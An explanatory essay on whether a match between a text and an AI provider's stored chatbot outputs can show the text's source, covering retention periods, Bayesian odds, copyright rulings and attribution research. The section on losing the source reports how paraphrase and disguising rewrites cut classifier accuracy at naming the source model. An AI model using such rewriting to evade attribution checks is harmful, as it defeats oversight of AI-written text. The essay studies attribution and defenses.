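Some of what a provider stores as model output is human writing. Suppose a nurse pastes her finished newsletter into a chatbot and asks it to correct the spelling. The provider logs the reply, which is her newsletter with a few small corrections. A later search for the newsletter finds a nearly perfect match. The two texts are connected, but the stored output derives from the newsletter.

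A stored output can also match an essay because someone other than the writer gave the essay to a chatbot. If a teacher pastes a pupil's essay into a chatbot and asks for a polished version to show the class, the log will contain most of the pupil's sentences. A second teacher who searches for the essay will then find them.

A provider that keeps prompts can catch many of these cases by checking whether the matching passage was already in the conversation when the model replied. The check has to include uploaded files and any web pages the software retrieved. It doesn't show who wrote the passage, because a user can paste in an answer from another company's chatbot. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people can also import whole chats from other AI platforms into Gemini. If Google searched all the text in its users' accounts, it could mistake a rival's answers for its own.

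Checking the prompt won't help with human writing that the model memorised in training, such as the Gettysburg Address, because nobody pasted it.

### Sources missing from the log

Text that a pupil copies from one company's chatbot may match a similar answer in another company's log. This is more likely when one model was trained on the other's responses. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions that developers trained the open model OLMo 2 partly on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o. An essay written with OLMo 2 could therefore resemble outputs that OpenAI has stored, even though OpenAI's logs don't contain its source.

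The company whose outputs are being searched may also have produced the source but since deleted it. The table gives the normal retention periods stated in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and the Gemini notice and Google's *Additional usage policies*. An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

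| Service | Normal retention of chats or replies |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
| Claude, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini app, default setting | 18 months |
| Gemini app, temporary chats | 72 hours |
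| Gemini API (May 2026) | 55 days |

All three companies keep some material for longer. Anthropic keeps chats that its safety systems flag for up to two years, and may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years.

Some replies are never logged. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible business customers can have OpenAI discard prompts and responses once it has processed them. If a homework app runs on such an account, OpenAI has no stored copy of what the app told a pupil. Anthropic, by contrast, has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, even for customers who previously had none, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. But when customers use those models through Amazon Bedrock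 or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud company. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, Google says it logs only prompts that its safety software flags, which would leave no replies to search.

Under these rules, some outputs stay in a log much longer than others. ChatGPT's saved chats can last for years, and at 3 billion replies a day, a year of undeleted chats would hold about 1.1 trillion outputs. A temporary chat is normally deleted within 30 days, so a teacher who checks an essay after six weeks may find a stranger's two-year-old answer but not the pupil's own chat. People who copy also have a reason to delete the chats they copied from, which makes it more likely that the closest surviving match belongs to somebody else.

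A company that still has the data may not be allowed to search it for this purpose. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that a court order to keep users' content indefinitely ended in September 2025. The company still held some data from April to September of that year, but could use it only to meet legal obligations. Google likewise limits the use of its Gemini API abuse logs to enforcing its policies. A service that checks authorship for schools would need different terms.

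### Dividing belief among the candidates

Each possible source competes with all the others. Let *π*ᵢ be the probability, before anyone compares the texts, that stored output *i* is the source, and let *L*ᵢ be the probability that someone working from it would write a text like this one. Candidate 0 stands for every source outside the log, including the writer's own knowledge, leaflets, rival models and deleted chats. With *n* stored outputs, Bayes' rule gives

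$$P(i\mid\text{text})=\frac{\pi_i L_i}{\pi_0L_0+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi_jL_j}$$

A similarity score is at best a guide to *L*ᵢ. It contains no information about *π*₀ or *L*₀, so a provider that ranks stored outputs by similarity omits the first term of the denominator.

For passage A, suppose 10,000 outputs in a log of 10 billion match the newsletter equally well. Even if the nurse admitted using the chatbot and her chat was certainly in the log, the top match would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the source.

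The chance is lower when the text may have come from outside. Suppose there is a 10% prior chance that it came from the log, spread evenly over the 10 billion outputs, so that each has a prior of 10⁻¹¹. Assume that only the matching outputs could have produced the text, and that anyone working from one of them would keep its advice. Suppose also that one text in a million from outside the log gives this advice. Then

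$$P(\text{top match})=\frac{10^{-11}}{0.9\times10^{-6}+10^{4}\times10^{-11}}=10^{-5}$$

The top match has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the source. All 10,000 matches together have a 10% chance of including the source, the same chance the log had before the search.

A somewhat better score for the top match wouldn't make it the likely source. Suppose the nurse would have been 100 times as likely to produce the newsletter's wording from that output as from any of the others. Even if the source had to be in the log, the chance that it was the top match would be 100/10,099, or about 1%.

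Passage B has far fewer candidates. Suppose the log holds 100,000 proposals for neighbourhood schemes, and only one matches the whole scheme. If the prior chance that the text came from the log is again 10%, each stored proposal has a prior of one in a million. The probability that the matching proposal is the source then depends on how often sources outside the log produce the same scheme.

| Frequency of the scheme outside the log | Chance that the single match is the source |
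|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 proposals | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 53% |
| 1 in 10 million | 92% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Deleted chats should be considered separately because the same model wrote them. Suppose the prior chance is 10% that the text came from the log, 10% that it came from a deleted chat missing from the log, and 80% that the writer worked unaided. One match among 100,000 stored proposals suggests that the model produces the scheme about once in 100,000 answers, so the deleted chats should contain it at about the same rate. If unaided writers produce it once in 10 million proposals, there is a 48% chance that the text came from the matched document, a 48% chance that it came from a deleted chat, and a 4% chance that the writer worked unaided. The text therefore has a 96% chance of having come from the model, but a 52% chance of having a source other than the matched document.

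A single occurrence gives only a rough estimate of how often the model produces the scheme. The usual 95% interval for a count of one is about 0.025 to 5.6, so the model might produce it anywhere from once in 4 million answers to once in 18,000. Across that range, the chance that the match is the source falls from 90% to 15%. If the user invented the scheme and typed it into the prompt, the low end of the model's rate is more plausible, and the match is probably the right document even though the idea came from the user.

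### Losing the source and keeping the signs of AI

Rewriting can hide which model wrote a text without hiding that a model wrote it, as in Armstrong's test on financial-risk passages. The test had seven candidate models, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The table compares a classifier based on words and word pairs with a neural network classifier.

| Treatment of the passages | Word-based classifier | Neural classifier |
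|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translation into another language and back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewrite meant to hide the source | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewrite in the style of human company reports | 29.0% | 9.4% |

The detector separated AI passages from human ones almost perfectly, but this result may overstate how well it works. The human texts were paragraphs from companies' annual filings, while the AI texts were summaries, so the classifier could have been detecting the difference in task. The drop in accuracy at naming the source doesn't depend on the human texts.

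Training on rewritten text can partly reverse this fall in accuracy. When Armstrong trained a classifier on examples of all four kinds of rewriting, it identified the right model more than 99% of the time. When the training left out the style rewrites, accuracy on them was 83.4%. A provider that knew how pupils disguise chatbot text could recover some of the lost evidence. But the classifier only had to pick one model out of seven, while a log search has to find one output among thousands from the same model.

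Similar candidates also cause trouble in the work of Jang and colleagues. They wanted to find out which "teacher" model had produced the answers used to train a "student" model. Their software, SCOUT, ignores vocabulary. It labels each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five labels, and measures the distance between the student's habits and each candidate's. It then subtracts the distance that other models typically have from that candidate and divides by the spread of those distances. The resulting score, *Z*, is lowest for the candidate that the student resembles most closely by this standard. SCOUT names that candidate only if its lead over the runner-up reaches a set minimum *τ*:

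$$Z_{\text{second}}-Z_{\text{best}}\ge\tau$$

SCOUT named the right teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT abstained every time. Exact attribution was much less accurate when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher. Successive releases of one model can write too similarly to tell apart, and so can models trained on each other's answers.

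A provider could require a similar lead before naming a stored output. For passage A, the best and second-best matches would be nearly tied, so the provider wouldn't name either. For passage B, the only match would have a large lead over other stored outputs, but the passage could still have come from a newspaper article or a deleted chat. SCOUT could detect a missing teacher because it combined a student's answers to 200 prompts, which is far more writing than one essay provides.

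### What copyright courts ask

Judges in copyright cases also have to decide what similarity proves. American law allows someone to write the same tune as an earlier composer if they didn't copy it, so similarity alone cannot settle a case. In *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, said that the owner must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts of it that copyright protects. Because direct evidence of copying is rare, a court may infer copying from similarity together with access to the earlier work.

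A company that owned a share of the royalties from Marvin Gaye's 1973 song "Let's Get It On" sued, claiming that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" had copied its four-chord progression and the timing of the chord changes. The second and fourth chords arrive slightly ahead of the beat. The company conceded that the chords alone could not support a claim, and relied on the combination of chords and timing.

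Sheeran's expert found the same combination in at least two earlier songs, "Georgy Girl" and "Since I Lost My Baby". The company's expert replied that the most popular recordings of those songs lacked it, and that the combination in Gaye's song was so "unmistakable" that Sheeran must have been referring to it. The court held that this assertion was not enough for a trial and ruled for Sheeran.

Its answer about the recordings separates two arguments that are easy to confuse. An older song can show that a combination is ordinary, whether or not the famous recording includes it. It can also show that both composers borrowed from a common source, but only if both had access to that source. The same distinction applies to passage B. An obscure 1995 proposal for a tool library with sliding fees would show that people can devise the scheme without AI, but it would explain this particular match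 only if the writer could have read it.

Two earlier songs prove that a combination isn't unique, but they don't show how common it is. The Second Circuit cites a case with better evidence on that point, *Boone v. Jackson* (2006), about the lyric "holla back". The defendants had found more than 30 contemporary American pop songs that used the phrase, and the claim failed. A provider can similarly check how common an idea is by counting the comparable human texts that contain it.

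The opinion also notes that the two chord progressions differed in the second of their four chords. That difference might barely affect a similarity score, which might also fail to distinguish rising fees from falling fees.

Copyright rulings are an imperfect guide to authorship because they also decide whether anyone can own the material. A musician may lawfully copy a common chord progression, so the Sheeran ruling doesn't establish that he took nothing from Gaye. A school may still care whether a pupil copied advice that is too ordinary for copyright to protect.

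### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Far fewer people have access to a stored reply than to a hit song. Normally only the person who asked for the reply has seen it, so a writer can't have copied a stranger's chat unless the stranger shared it. A match from the writer's own account is therefore much stronger evidence of the source than a closer match from someone else's.

Suppose half of the pupils who ask a chatbot about an assignment use its answer, and 30% of unaided pupils would give the same sleep tips anyway. If a pupil's essay matches a reply in their own account from before the deadline, the probability that they used it rises from 50% to 77%. For passage B, if only one unaided pupil in 100,000 would think of the scheme, the probability rises above 99.99%. Whoever investigates the match then has to check the prompts to see whether the pupil gave the scheme to the chatbot.

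This evidence is hard to obtain fairly. To look for it, a provider would have to connect a named person with a private account. A pupil can volunteer their chat history, but may have deleted the relevant chat first, and an innocent pupil who uses temporary chats has no history to show. Schools with their own accounts can obtain it more easily, because OpenAI lets administrators of ChatGPT Edu, its version for education, control how long conversations are kept.

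The order of events can rule a source out. If an email proves that the nurse finished her newsletter before the model wrote a reply, she didn't copy that reply. Suppose 10,000 matches entered the log evenly over 30 days, and she sent the newsletter at the end of the third day. The dates would eliminate 9,000 matches and leave 1,000, still far too many to identify one as the source. For passage B, an email older than the single match would clear the writer of copying it and raise the possibility that someone had pasted the proposal into the chatbot. The email's date must come from a trustworthy record, such as a school server, since people can easily change the dates on their own files.

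Mistakes and odd details can be stronger evidence of a shared source than sound advice, because two people may give the same good advice just because it is good. Suppose a stored version of passage B credits the scheme to a 1987 trial in a town that never held one, and the essay mentions the same trial. It is very unlikely that the essay's writer invented the trial independently. But if the model invents that trial in one proposal in 50, the error appears in about 2,000 of 100,000 stored proposals. The error therefore identifies the model, or a web page from which the model took it, but not the particular proposal. An error that occurs in only one stored proposal would be much better evidence that the essay came from that proposal.

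Drafts show how a text developed. If the writer of passage B had notes that began with a free tool library, added a charge, and later made the charge fall with use, those notes would support independent work, especially if they predated any chat about the scheme. A document history in which the whole proposal appears in one paste suggests that it came from somewhere else, possibly the writer's own notebook. Drafts can also make copied text look original, since a chatbot can produce rough versions on request and a person can retype its reply. A lack of drafts proves little about a short newsletter written in one sitting.

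A search of the web and the model's training data can uncover an earlier source that both texts drew on, or a passage the model memorised. For passage A, the search would return far too many pages to tell which one the nurse had read. For passage B, a single newspaper article could explain both texts if it was published before either of them. A later article might have come from a chatbot.

Outsiders can search the training data of only a few models, such as those covered by OLMoTrace, so finding no match there or on the web proves little. The writer may also have heard the idea in a lesson or from a neighbour, which would leave no text to search.
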